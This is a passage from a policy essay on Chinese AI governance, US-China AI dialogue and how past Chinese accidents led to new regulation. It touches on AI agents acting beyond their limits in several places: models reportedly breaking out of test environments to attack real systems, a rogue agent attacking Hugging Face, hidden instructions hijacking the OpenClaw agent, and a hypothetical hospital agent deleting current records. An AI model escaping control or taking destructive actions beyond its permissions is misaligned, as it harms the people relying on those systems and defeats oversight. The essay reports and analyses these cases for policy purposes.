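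This criticism is reasonable, since a company with a strong position can gain from rules that keep others out. American critics such as the former White House official David Sacks made the same complaint. But the danger can be real even if the company has a commercial motive. In the same month, China's own standards committee, TC260, warned in its Framework 3.0 about models that broke out of test environments and attacked real systems.

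The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang made a better objection. He said that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants restrictions that widen the American lead. In the worked example, this is like asking China to choose caution while ensuring it gets less than 6 for doing so. The American law scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise thinks China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States seek a mutual agreement by threatening to severely restrict trade. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also help Global Times persuade its readers that American safety policy is really about dominance.

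### Support for limits in China

On 8 December 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown in AI development. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). She supported prompt action to "strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and said China preferred to work through the UN and other multilateral bodies. Safeguards need not slow development, since a government can require better shutdown controls while its companies develop new models as fast as they can.

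Liu Wei, who runs a human–machine interaction laboratory in Beijing, came closer to supporting a limit on capability. He told Ma that companies such as DeepSeek had tightened their release rules because growth in the technology's capabilities "must be accompanied by constraints at some level". In the same article he accused Amodei of turning safety into a zero-sum contest, but he evidently doesn't regard limits themselves as an American trick.

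Foreign observers disagree about how widely Chinese experts share this concern. Paul Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, describes a fast-growing safety community that includes Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, which studies catastrophic and existential risks. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on safety at the Shanghai conference "could have been written by me". Graylin, who attended the same conference, found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. He expects China to be more receptive to cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

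Triolo and Graylin may both be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing companies and regulators. The institutes have limited power. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most technically capable of them, can legally demand to test another developer's model before release.

The claim that China will not slow down is unproven but hard to dismiss. China has not refused to slow down, and it may limit some AI for its own reasons. Amodei himself thinks a global slowdown is more likely to come from democracies restricting China's access to technology while the Communist Party restrains AI that threatens its rule. In the worked example, a threat to the Party counts as damage to the maker, which makes caution more attractive whatever the rival does. But the Party could be very careful about AI that spreads forbidden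 ideas and still be careless about AI that can attack foreign computers.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during the visit the two sides agreed to continue exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, to hold another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

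Neither side publicly agreed to delay a model, share test results or limit its computing power. The incident channel is the more concrete promise. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, two months after the promise, that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

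A working channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese servers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. The channel would do less to slow the race, because a government can report an accident and still release its next model the following week. Each side may also hesitate to admit a failure that reveals what its best models can do.

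Graylin suggests building on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the American and Soviet navies tried to prevent dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. An AI version would need shared definitions of an incident, a standard form for reporting one and agreed thresholds for raising the alarm. He also suggests shared tests whose results both sides accept. These could matter most in the version of the example where each country copies its rival, because such results would give each some evidence that the other is being careful. But even good tests would not reveal a model that a government or company kept secret.

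Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Many Americans doubt that China would, so an agreement that both sides can verify in small steps is more realistic than a general promise to slow down.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

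China has put more diplomatic effort into a body that the United States has not joined. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

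People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it. The figure of 38 suggests that more members joined after the July ceremony.

Members commit to promoting international cooperation and helping to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China says the organization will focus on practical partnerships and on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and resources. Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asian countries and the African Union. None of these published aims requires a member to test a frontier model, report an accident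 or hold back a dangerous release.

WAICO may compete with the UN, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva about ten days before the signing. Graylin thinks that China intends to compete but that WAICO's work on training and access to computing power overlaps with what the UN wants to do. He therefore recommends that Western countries take part in WAICO as observers or help write its evaluation standards.

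WAICO can't resolve the race over frontier models while the United States stays outside it and neither country has promised any limits. But it may indirectly ease the pressure on Beijing. If WAICO helps dozens of countries adopt affordable Chinese models, China can gain customers and influence without having the world's most capable model. Those models would also be more widely used, so WAICO's members would have good reason to ask how carefully Chinese developers tested them.

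## How major accidents have changed Chinese technology policy

Diplomacy has not yet led Beijing or Washington to promise to hold back a dangerous model. A serious accident might change priorities faster. China's government has tightened rules after several events outside AI: poisoned milk, a train collision, a foreign nuclear disaster, the birth of gene-edited babies and a fatal crash in a car with driver assistance. To judge what each event changed, we need to know what happened, what officials tightened and how soon, what they had already planned, and whether growth later became a priority again.

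### From accident to rule

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when three separate "streams" meet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the streams as recognition of a problem, a workable proposal, and political conditions that favour action. Kingdon thought problems often need a push to get officials' attention. He called this push a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience.

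That definition is loose enough to explain almost any policy after the fact. Birkland (2018) argues that it was too broad and reserves the term for sudden, unpredictable events that push other business aside. In earlier work, he also required that the event be fairly rare, harm or threaten an identifiable group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Chinese cases often fail this last condition because officials may know about a harm weeks before the public does.

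The narrower definition leaves out near misses, warnings and slow harms. On a railway, a collision is a focusing event. A signal failure where the driver stops in time is a near miss, an engineer's memo about faulty signals is a warning, and hearing loss among people who live beside the line is a slow harm. Officials can act on these last three, but they are under much less pressure to do so than after a collision.

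An accident usually leads to a new rule in four steps:

1. People outside the responsible agency learn of the harm.
2. They blame something that a rule could change, such as a design or a negligent inspector, and not bad luck.
3. Someone already has a proposal that fits.
4. An official with enough power gains by adopting it, or fears punishment for doing nothing.

In China, censors can interrupt the first two steps by removing reports or steering blame toward a single company, but they don't always succeed. In *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, Wu traced four national policies and found that media reports on specific events were a major force for change, while the public's influence was sporadic and depended on the incident and on who was affected. According to *The dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, a summary of the same study, a new dairy safety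 standard reached the government's agenda in under a year, while rural health reform took eighteen years. All four policies eventually changed, so the study can't show how often scandals fail to change policy.

Beijing can also skip the third step. After a bad accident, it often orders every province to inspect a whole industry simultaneously for a fixed number of months, and threatens to punish officials who miss something. Scholars call this campaign-style enforcement. Inspectors can act quickly because they apply existing rules. The enforcement tends to fade because they go back to their ordinary work.

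### Melamine in milk, 2008

Chinese milk suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk because it raised the results of protein tests. The melamine damaged infants' kidneys. Six babies died, and the health ministry counted about 294,000 who fell ill.

The dairy company Sanlu had received complaints about its infant formula since late 2007 and told its city government about the problem on 2 August 2008, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. The public learned of it on 11 September, when a Shanghai newspaper named the company. Parents therefore kept buying the formula for about 40 days after local officials knew.

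Within about a week, the central government abolished an exemption that had spared leading food brands from routine inspection. The head of the national quality agency resigned on 22 September, and the State Council issued a dairy regulation on 9 October. The legislature passed a Food Safety Law the following February, but the law did not originate with the scandal, since lawmakers had read the draft twice before the press named Sanlu.

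Beijing wanted fewer and larger dairy producers, not a smaller industry. Enforcement was still severe two and a half years after the scandal. In 2011, regulators renewed the licences of only 643 out of 1,176 dairy companies. But in 2010 the health ministry had lowered the minimum protein content of raw milk from 2.95 to 2.8 percent. Critics accused the big processors of writing the standard for themselves. Its defenders said that small farmers couldn't meet the old minimum and that a lower one gave them less reason to fake the test. That argument is reasonable, since the scandal had been about faked protein.

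The milk scandal is also good evidence for the official argument that safety supports growth, because many Chinese parents switched to foreign formula and kept buying it for years.

### Reactors and railways, 2011

On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations and ordered inspections of all those existing or under construction. Nobody in China had been hurt and no Chinese official was to blame, which probably made it easier to act.

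Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, China had an official target of 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, and planners were preparing to raise it to 70 or more. The State Council resumed approvals in October 2012, after a 19-month suspension, and set a 2020 target of 58 gigawatts. It also required new reactors to meet third-generation safety standards, the latest at the time, and ruled out inland sites until at least 2015. China reached only about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2020.

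The growth goal returned, and in August 2024 the State Council approved 11 reactors at once. But the government had still not approved an inland nuclear power station by then, so its caution about inland sites far outlasted the pause, even though the accident had happened abroad.

On 23 July 2011, lightning stopped a high-speed train near Wenzhou in eastern China, a signal failed, and a second train ran into the first. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. The State Council's final report blamed "major design flaws" in equipment, relaxed safety controls and a poor emergency response, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chinese rail crash caused by design flaws, relaxed safety controls* (2012).

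Passengers posted about the crash online within minutes, so officials had little chance to control the first reports. They made things worse at the site, where workers buried parts of the wreck. *End of the high-speed myth?* (Lu, Shen and Zhu) calls the treatment of the carriages even harder to comprehend than the collision, since investigators could have examined them. Censors told news organisations to play the story down, but many ignored the instruction for several days.

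Within days of the crash, the railways ministry dismissed senior officials of the Shanghai railway bureau and ordered a two-month safety review. Eighteen days after the crash, the State Council announced that the fastest trains would slow from about 350 to 300 kilometres per hour from September. The railways minister also said he would suspend new projects during safety checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to slow its high-speed trains*. But the crash mainly gave him the authority to go further than he already had. He had announced a top speed of 300 kilometres per hour in April, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in August. He had taken over after his predecessor lost the post in a corruption scandal, and he worried that graft had made the new lines less safe.

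Beijing Review (2011) reports that investment in railway infrastructure fell from over 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011, with only 400 billion planned for 2012. It attributes part of the fall to tighter credit, so the crash can't explain all of it. As economic growth slowed in 2012, planners raised that year's railway spending several times, and by 2014 total railway investment was almost back to its 2010 level. Chinese trains did not run at 350 kilometres per hour again until September 2017, when service at that speed began between Beijing and Shanghai.

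An earlier crash suggests that a higher death toll does not necessarily lead to a larger change in policy. In April 2008 a collision on a conventional line in Shandong killed 72 people, many more than at Wenzhou. Officials lost their jobs, but that November the government expanded railway building to stimulate the economy. The Wenzhou crash involved high-speed rail, which leaders had just promoted to the world, and millions of people followed it on social media. The state of the economy also differed, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

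### Gene-edited babies, 2018

In late November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. No one had died, and doctors could not say whether the girls would be harmed, but the announcement was a focusing event because a researcher had done something that nearly all of his colleagues considered unacceptable. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned him within a day.

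The government ordered those involved to stop work three days after news broke that the scientist He Jiankui had created gene-edited babies. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already ruled out such births, but breaking them was not itself a crime, so prosecutors had to charge him with practising medicine illegally.

China took much longer to close that gap. The legislature was already revising the Criminal Law, and in December 2020 it added an offence of implanting edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The health commission had published a draft regulation on clinical use of new biomedical technologies in February 2019, three months after the scandal. The State Council did not issue the final version until the autumn of 2025, and it took effect in May 2026.

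Neither rule stopped gene editing in laboratories or in treatments whose genetic changes patients would not pass on to their children. China continued to promote the field, and its five-year plan for 2021–2025 named genetics and biotechnology as a research priority.

### The Xiaomi crash, 2025

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway with driver assistance switched on. The system detected a construction barrier and warned the driver, who took over and slowed to 97 km/h but could not avoid the obstacle, according to the company's account as relayed in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025). All three people in the car died.

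On 16 April, the industry ministry MIIT called in dozens of carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what driver assistance can do and to standardise software updates sent to cars already on the road, according to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). The government had chosen the state-owned carmaker Changan to start testing Level 3 systems that month. These systems let drivers take their eyes off the road in some conditions. The government paused the tests after the crash, a source told Reuters in TimesLIVE's *China seeks safe and quick progress on assisted driving technology* (2025).

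In September MIIT published a draft safety standard for the less advanced Level 2 systems, in which the driver must stay attentive. The draft came less than six months after a crash, but work on it had begun in January 2024, according to the committee's drafting note. The committee had held nine meetings by the time of the crash, the last only two weeks before. MIIT and the market regulator had also issued a notice in February 2025 requiring carmakers to report a fatal accident involving these systems within 24 hours, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

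The crash probably sped up the standard. Company representatives met in Tianjin in late April and wrote the first complete draft in nine days. The trade newspaper China Automotive News said that the accident had accelerated work on the standard. The official timetable is less clear evidence of this. SMM's *Proposal for Mandatory National Standard on Safety Requirements* (2025) gives the project 22 months and dates the application to March 2024. The final standard came out about five months late if the 22 months are counted from then, but about nine months early if they are counted from June 2025, when the authorities were still consulting on whether to open the project.

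The September draft sets detailed rules to address misuse. If a driver looks away from the road, the car must give a first warning within 5 seconds. If the driver ignores every warning, the car must begin a safe stop within about 23 seconds. Li (2025) reports in *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* that the car must then disable the system for at least 30 minutes. The draft also includes a test in which the car must avoid a roadworks site, the kind of obstacle that the SU7 hit. The committee listed typical accident scenarios among the sources for its tests, but did not say whether the SU7 crash was one of them.

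Door-handle requirements are clearer evidence that an accident can lead to a new rule. Regulators began drafting them after the March crash. In October 2025, bystanders couldn't open the doors of another burning SU7, and analysts expected the driver's death to strengthen the case for the requirements, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025).

None of this held back sales for long, if at all. Carmakers sold 7.76 million new cars with driver assistance in the first seven months of 2025, 21.3 percent more than a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars had driver assistance, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The final standard came out in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, 21 months after the crash.

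Level 3 also returned in December 2025, when MIIT approved two cars from state-owned makers for use in designated areas of Chongqing and Beijing, according to Malay Mail's *China approves first two level-3 autonomous driving cars from state-owned automakers* (2025). The approvals came less than nine months after the crash and slightly ahead of the 2026 date that Reuters' source had given.

Officials have continued to tighten control over automated driving as they expand its use. In the summer of 2026, they issued a mandatory standard for more highly automated cars. In August, a vice minister promised both stricter testing and production checks and wider access to roads, according to MLex's *China plans tighter EV, autonomous-driving oversight through 2030, official says* (2026).

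### Two chemical explosions

These five cases make Chinese regulation look responsive, partly because people remember the accidents that led to reform. A fairer test would also include industries where the same kind of disaster happened again.

On 12 August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing. State Council investigators found that officials had let the company store far more dangerous material than allowed, too close to homes, and for a time without a valid licence. The central government ordered nationwide inspections within days, and courts later sentenced 49 people, about half of them officials. In late 2016 the State Council began a programme, due to end in November 2019, to bring dangerous chemicals under control.

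The programme still had eight months to run when a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, exploded on 21 March 2019, killing 78 people. The plant had illegally stored waste that heated up and caught fire. Regulators already knew the plant was dangerous. National inspectors had listed 13 safety problems there the year before, and local authorities had fined the company several times. The failure was in how authorities responded to the problems inspectors had found. Closing a plant would have meant losing local jobs and tax revenue, and until something exploded, officials faced few consequences for leaving it open.

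Beijing responded with more inspections, and the local government shut the whole chemical park. The legislature later addressed the main weakness by making it a crime to ignore certain serious hazards even before anyone is hurt. In 2021 it also raised the maximum fine for the worst accidents to 100 million yuan. But the government began another three-year campaign in 2020 and another in 2024, which suggests that the earlier ones had not produced lasting habits.

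Campaigns may still do some good. Official figures show that deaths in workplace accidents fell from about 43,000 in 2016 to 27,000 in 2020. Deaths would have fallen somewhat anyway as mines closed and factories modernised, and local officials have reasons to underreport them. The two explosions show that a national campaign was not enough to close a plant whose dangers were already on record, but they can't show that tightening failed everywhere.

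The milk scandal also had a precedent in 2004, when fake infant formula with hardly any nutrients killed about a dozen babies in Fuyang, Anhui province. The State Council responded with a national decision on food safety, but four years later large brands were still exempt from inspection.

### Speed, aim and duration

Times in the table start from the accident, except in the milk and gene-edited baby cases, where they start from the day the public learned of the harm.

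| Case | First national action | Main lasting rules | Already planned? | Growth goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine milk, 2008 | About a week | Dairy regulation after 4 weeks; Food Safety Law after 5 months | Food Safety Law already in draft | No halt; fewer, larger producers |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 5 days | Stricter reactor standards and limits on inland sites after 19 months | No; planners wanted faster growth | Approvals resumed after 19 months, with a lower target than planners had wanted |
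| Wenzhou trains, 2011 | Days | Lower top speed, announced after 18 days and kept for 6 years | Partly; a cut announced in April | Investment almost recovered by 2014 |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | 3 days | Criminal offence after 2 years; full regulation after almost 7 | Guidelines without criminal penalties | Research continued |
| Xiaomi crash, 2025 | 18 days | Safety standard after 15 months, in force after 21 | Yes; drafting since January 2024 | Level 3 cars approved in under 9 months |
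| Tianjin explosion, 2015 | Days | Three-year programme after 15 months | Rules existed but officials ignored them | No national halt |
| Xiangshui explosion, 2019 | Days | New offence after 21 months; higher fines after 27 | Earlier programme still running | Local park closed; no national halt |

Chinese leaders can evidently give orders within days of an accident, but new binding rules come quickly only when somebody has already drafted most of them. The dairy regulation is a partial exception. The State Council issued it within a month, but it covered a single product and a known chemical. Officials took almost seven years to issue rules for biomedical technology, where they had to work out a new system. Existing drafts, even ones that seem stalled, may therefore affect policy after an accident more than leaders' speeches do.

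Officials mostly responded to accidents by targeting the particular product or practice that had caused the harm. They halted expansion only in railways, nuclear power and Level 3 cars, where companies needed the state's money or approval to expand. Even in those industries, they kept the goal of growth. The pauses lasted from several months to about a year and a half, and approvals tended to resume when the economy needed investment or the industry could show improvement.

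How long a restriction lasted seems to have depended on its form. Criminal offences, reactor standards and licensing decisions remained in place after the public anger that produced them had faded, but inspections did not, at least in the chemical industry. Seven cases are too few to prove this pattern, and local opposition might have blocked inland reactors even without the restriction on them, which lasted the longest.

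### Where AI differs from trains and milk

The Chinese government could stop approving reactors because there were few of them and state-owned companies built them all. It could slow every high-speed train because one ministry ran the railway. It has similar power over a public chatbot, but much less over a model that people have already downloaded.

Harm from AI may also leave less physical evidence of its cause. Doctors could find kidney stones in infants who had drunk contaminated milk, and train crash investigators could examine a signal. If nobody can trace a cyberattack to a particular model, regulators will struggle to decide what to fix.

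Driver assistance is the closest of these technologies to AI, and the committee could test a proposed limit on real cars before imposing it. For loss of control over AI, regulators may have only near misses and warnings to learn from, and these put much less pressure on officials than accidents do.

Foreign competition may also make it harder to pause AI development. Stopping a dairy line didn't give another country a technological lead. According to TimesLIVE, Chinese officials wanted rules for Level 3 cars that would not leave their carmakers behind American and European rivals. They would probably worry more about falling behind on frontier models. China's response to Fukushima is some evidence against this, since it accepted a 19-month delay in an industry it hoped to lead, but no rival was likely to gain a lasting advantage in that time.

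The gene-editing case may be the most useful precedent for frontier AI risk because the government acted even though no one had died. A researcher openly broke a rule that his profession accepted, and the government turned that rule into criminal law. Chinese AI developers have begun to write their own red lines, but they don't yet agree on where to draw them, and a company that crossed one might not announce it.

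## What a major AI incident would change in China

China's past accidents make it believable that a serious AI incident would move Beijing from promoting AI to controlling it. That claim has five steps:

1. National leaders learn of the harm.
2. They blame AI, and not a careless manager, a foreign enemy or bad luck.
3. They tighten control.
4. The new rules fit the cause.
5. The rules last once attention has moved on.

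Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Beijing would then tighten control about half the time, but end up with lasting rules that address the incident's cause only about a third of the time. So the claim that an incident would bring better protection could easily be wrong even if control did tighten.

China has not yet had an AI disaster of its own. The evidence so far comes from foreign shocks and one domestic scare.

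### Mythos and the fear of being left out

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. A small group of American companies and organisations got early access to repair their own systems. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several Chinese reactions, and few of the writers doubted Anthropic's account. One pseudonymous security researcher joked that half the people in the business should jump into a river, but also said the flaws did not yet let anyone empty a stranger's Alipay account.

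China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC worried most about Chinese firms lacking access to Mythos. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software as American ones. American firms could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in that software, while Chinese firms would have to search for them without it and stay exposed for longer.

Chinese regulators were paying attention by June. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026) describes a seminar on 16 June that drew nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear of a closed American model that China could not use.

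The state security minister, Chen Yixin, made the worry public in his September essay. He did not accuse anyone of using Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight (China Daily, 2026, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*). A law covering research would go further than the registration system. But Chen also asked for more research on chips and software.

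Mythos therefore led to the first step in the claim, but not the second. Chinese leaders learned of the danger, but they mostly saw it as a danger from American AI, which gives them little reason to limit Chinese developers.

### Rogue agents and broken cryptography

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the defenders relied on a Chinese model. This gave Chinese open models another commercial boost, ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) reports. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, responded to the attack by arguing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions".

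Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited such incidents in September to argue for slower development. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose this type of risk, and said Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Anyone who shares Xu's view will see each American accident as a sign that China is behind. TC260, in its non-binding Framework 3.0, drew the opposite lesson from similar incidents.

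The latest shock came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Xinhua reported this neutrally the next day and included no response from Chinese officials. The technology outlet 智东西 reported the news alongside similar findings by MiniMax, which it presented as a Chinese breakthrough (*OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移*, 2026). Only a few days have passed, so it is too early to judge the policy response.

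China was already replacing older encryption, and AI was helping. It opened an international competition for new standards in February 2025 and published 119 proposals in September 2026 for researchers to attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that two months later, researchers in Finland and China had compiled 556 security findings. They credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 of these, including 25 critical ones. Z.ai's model contributed to 56 of the 63. Since nobody relies on the proposed standards yet, designers can repair or drop the weak ones with little disruption. This is one of the clearest examples of more capable AI making a country safer, but the benefit depends on defenders finding the flaws before attackers do.

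### Cause or only sequence

Several Chinese policy moves followed these shocks. Timing alone is weak evidence, because Beijing was already doing more about AI safety before 2026.

| Move | Recent shock | Evidence that the shock caused it | Evidence that it was coming anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and limits on OpenClaw, February–March 2026 | OpenClaw's rapid spread in China | Agencies named the product and its faults | None apparent |
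| AI dialogue with the United States, May | Mythos, April | Close timing | The two governments had met on AI in 2024, and a leaders' summit was due |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark, July | Mythos, April | Timing only | The stated reason was weak existing frameworks |
| Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system, September | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | He named both models | Planners had asked for something similar in March |

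OpenClaw, the agent that several Chinese districts subsidised, is the clearest case of cause and effect. On 5 February, a month before the first subsidies, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In March the national cybersecurity response team, CNCERT, added warnings about hidden instructions that could hijack the agent. It also said that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data, according to an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). So Beijing can act before a disaster when a product is spreading at home and its faults are easy to describe. But its limits on OpenClaw covered only state bodies, and private users kept using the agent.

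The benchmark is the weakest case. On 13 July a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a common test for AI models. Richard Chen lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of them covers hacking skill, which a centre alarmed by Mythos would presumably want to measure, although testers will try to get around models' refusals. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. Registration also tests for 31 risks, so the centre may largely be turning an existing requirement into a shared tool.

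Chen Yixin clearly took his example from Mythos, but probably not the idea behind his call. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* records that at meetings in March, before Anthropic announced the model, the NDRC asked for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks. The founder of the security company 360 warned of "hacker agents" at the same meetings. An essay from 2025, apparently also by Chen, had urged risk assessment and prevention, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025).

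It is harder to tell how much Mythos contributed to the talks with Washington. A reporter raised the talks at a Foreign Ministry briefing on 7 May, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes this as the first time the subject had clearly returned to public view since the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Concordia AI's newsletter reported the launch of a dialogue on 22 May. Mythos gave both governments something to discuss, but their leaders were about to meet and needed an agenda anyway.

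### What Beijing has ready

China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, tells authorities to monitor AI safety. Zhang and colleagues note that the plan lists AI alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infer that officials are seriously considering catastrophic risks. But the list also includes weather and road traffic, so it supports only the weaker claim that officials want to monitor AI.

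The plan also has no emergency category for AI, so officials would have to classify an AI accident as something else, most likely a cybersecurity incident. The classification affects who takes charge. The CAC coordinates cybersecurity and data incidents, the health commission handles medical emergencies, the emergency ministry handles industrial accidents, and the police coordinate threats to public order. A province normally commands the response to a major event, but the central leadership can set up its own headquarters. Officials must raise the level of response decisively if an event is improbable, very dangerous and outside normal experience, an instruction that suits AI well.

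TC260 has written a more specific guide for companies that run generative AI services. It issued a draft in December 2024 and the final text in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service, business losses and harm to society (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). It also covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Trivium China titled its note on the guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), and the guide refers only briefly to frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. It would help a company much more with a chatbot that starts insulting national leaders than with a model that has copied itself to another company's servers.

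Since 1 November 2025, anyone who runs a network in China has been legally required to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025)). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and others have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) gives a limit of 30 minutes for the most critical events. According to the CAC's explanation of the rules, an incident can result from a software defect as well as an attack, but it must harm a network, its data or the services that run on it, and also negatively affect the country, society or the economy.

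Practice for an AI emergency is less developed. The national plan requires regular drills for every emergency plan and holds officials responsible if they skip them, but it sets no drills specifically for AI. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in March 2026 that several departments jointly run an AI emergency system with regular drills. Zhang and colleagues want companies, computing providers and agencies to rehearse past incidents and near misses. A drill would be cheap and could test basic things, such as whether a hospital can still find its patients' records after it switches off an AI agent.

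Officials have ample power to stop a public AI service. The CAC can suspend a chatbot, and in an emergency local authorities can halt business, production and transport in a threatened area. That power is probably broad enough to shut a data centre. It is less clear that officials have the legal power to stop a company from training or using a model internally. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior legal scholar argued that the central government should have authority to pause AI development, which suggests that current law does not clearly provide it. In practice, a Chinese company would be very unlikely to refuse a request from the Party leadership, but the leaders would need to know which company to contact.

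### An agent stops a city's hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals in one city use the same AI agent to manage appointments, drug orders and records. After an update, the agent misreads an instruction to archive old files and deletes current ones. Doctors cannot check allergies or doses, and several patients die.

The public would know within hours because patients and their families would post about it. The hospitals would also have to report the failure, even though nobody had attacked them. The province would probably command the response, with the CAC handling the technical side and the health commission looking after patients. If the agent had frozen the city's payments instead, officials could treat the event as a cybersecurity incident or a financial one. The national plan puts financial emergencies in the same class as crime and unrest, so the police might have grounds to coordinate the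 response, and the central bank would certainly want a role in it.

Leaders might blame the update, the vendor, or the managers who kept no backups, and each would be partly at fault. Leaders could address all three problems without changing their minds about AI. They would probably suspend that agent nationwide, inspect hospitals and banks for a few months, and require a person to approve any large deletion.

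Such a rule might come fairly quickly. Past accidents led to binding rules soonest when a draft already existed, and TC260 published a draft guide on the safe use of AI in January 2026. Its drafters include the health commission's information centre, two of the largest state banks and the payments company Ant. The June seminar on Mythos also gave the finance sector some preparation, as did experts' calls in October for stronger oversight, reported in China Daily's *Finance sector AI oversight encouraged* (2026). Officials know these industries well, and limits on an agent's permissions would address what went wrong. A requirement built into hospital software would probably last after the inspections faded.

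The main danger is that local officials would conceal the failure in the first day or two. Those who bought the agent to meet an adoption target would have good reason to call the failure an ordinary computer fault. The national plan forbids late, false or incomplete reports and any obstruction of reporting. But the same officials are accountable for the response, so an honest report could end their careers. If censors also deleted patients' posts as rumours, leaders in Beijing would lose their best independent source of information, and other cities using the same agent would get no warning.

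### A Chinese open model attacks a foreign port
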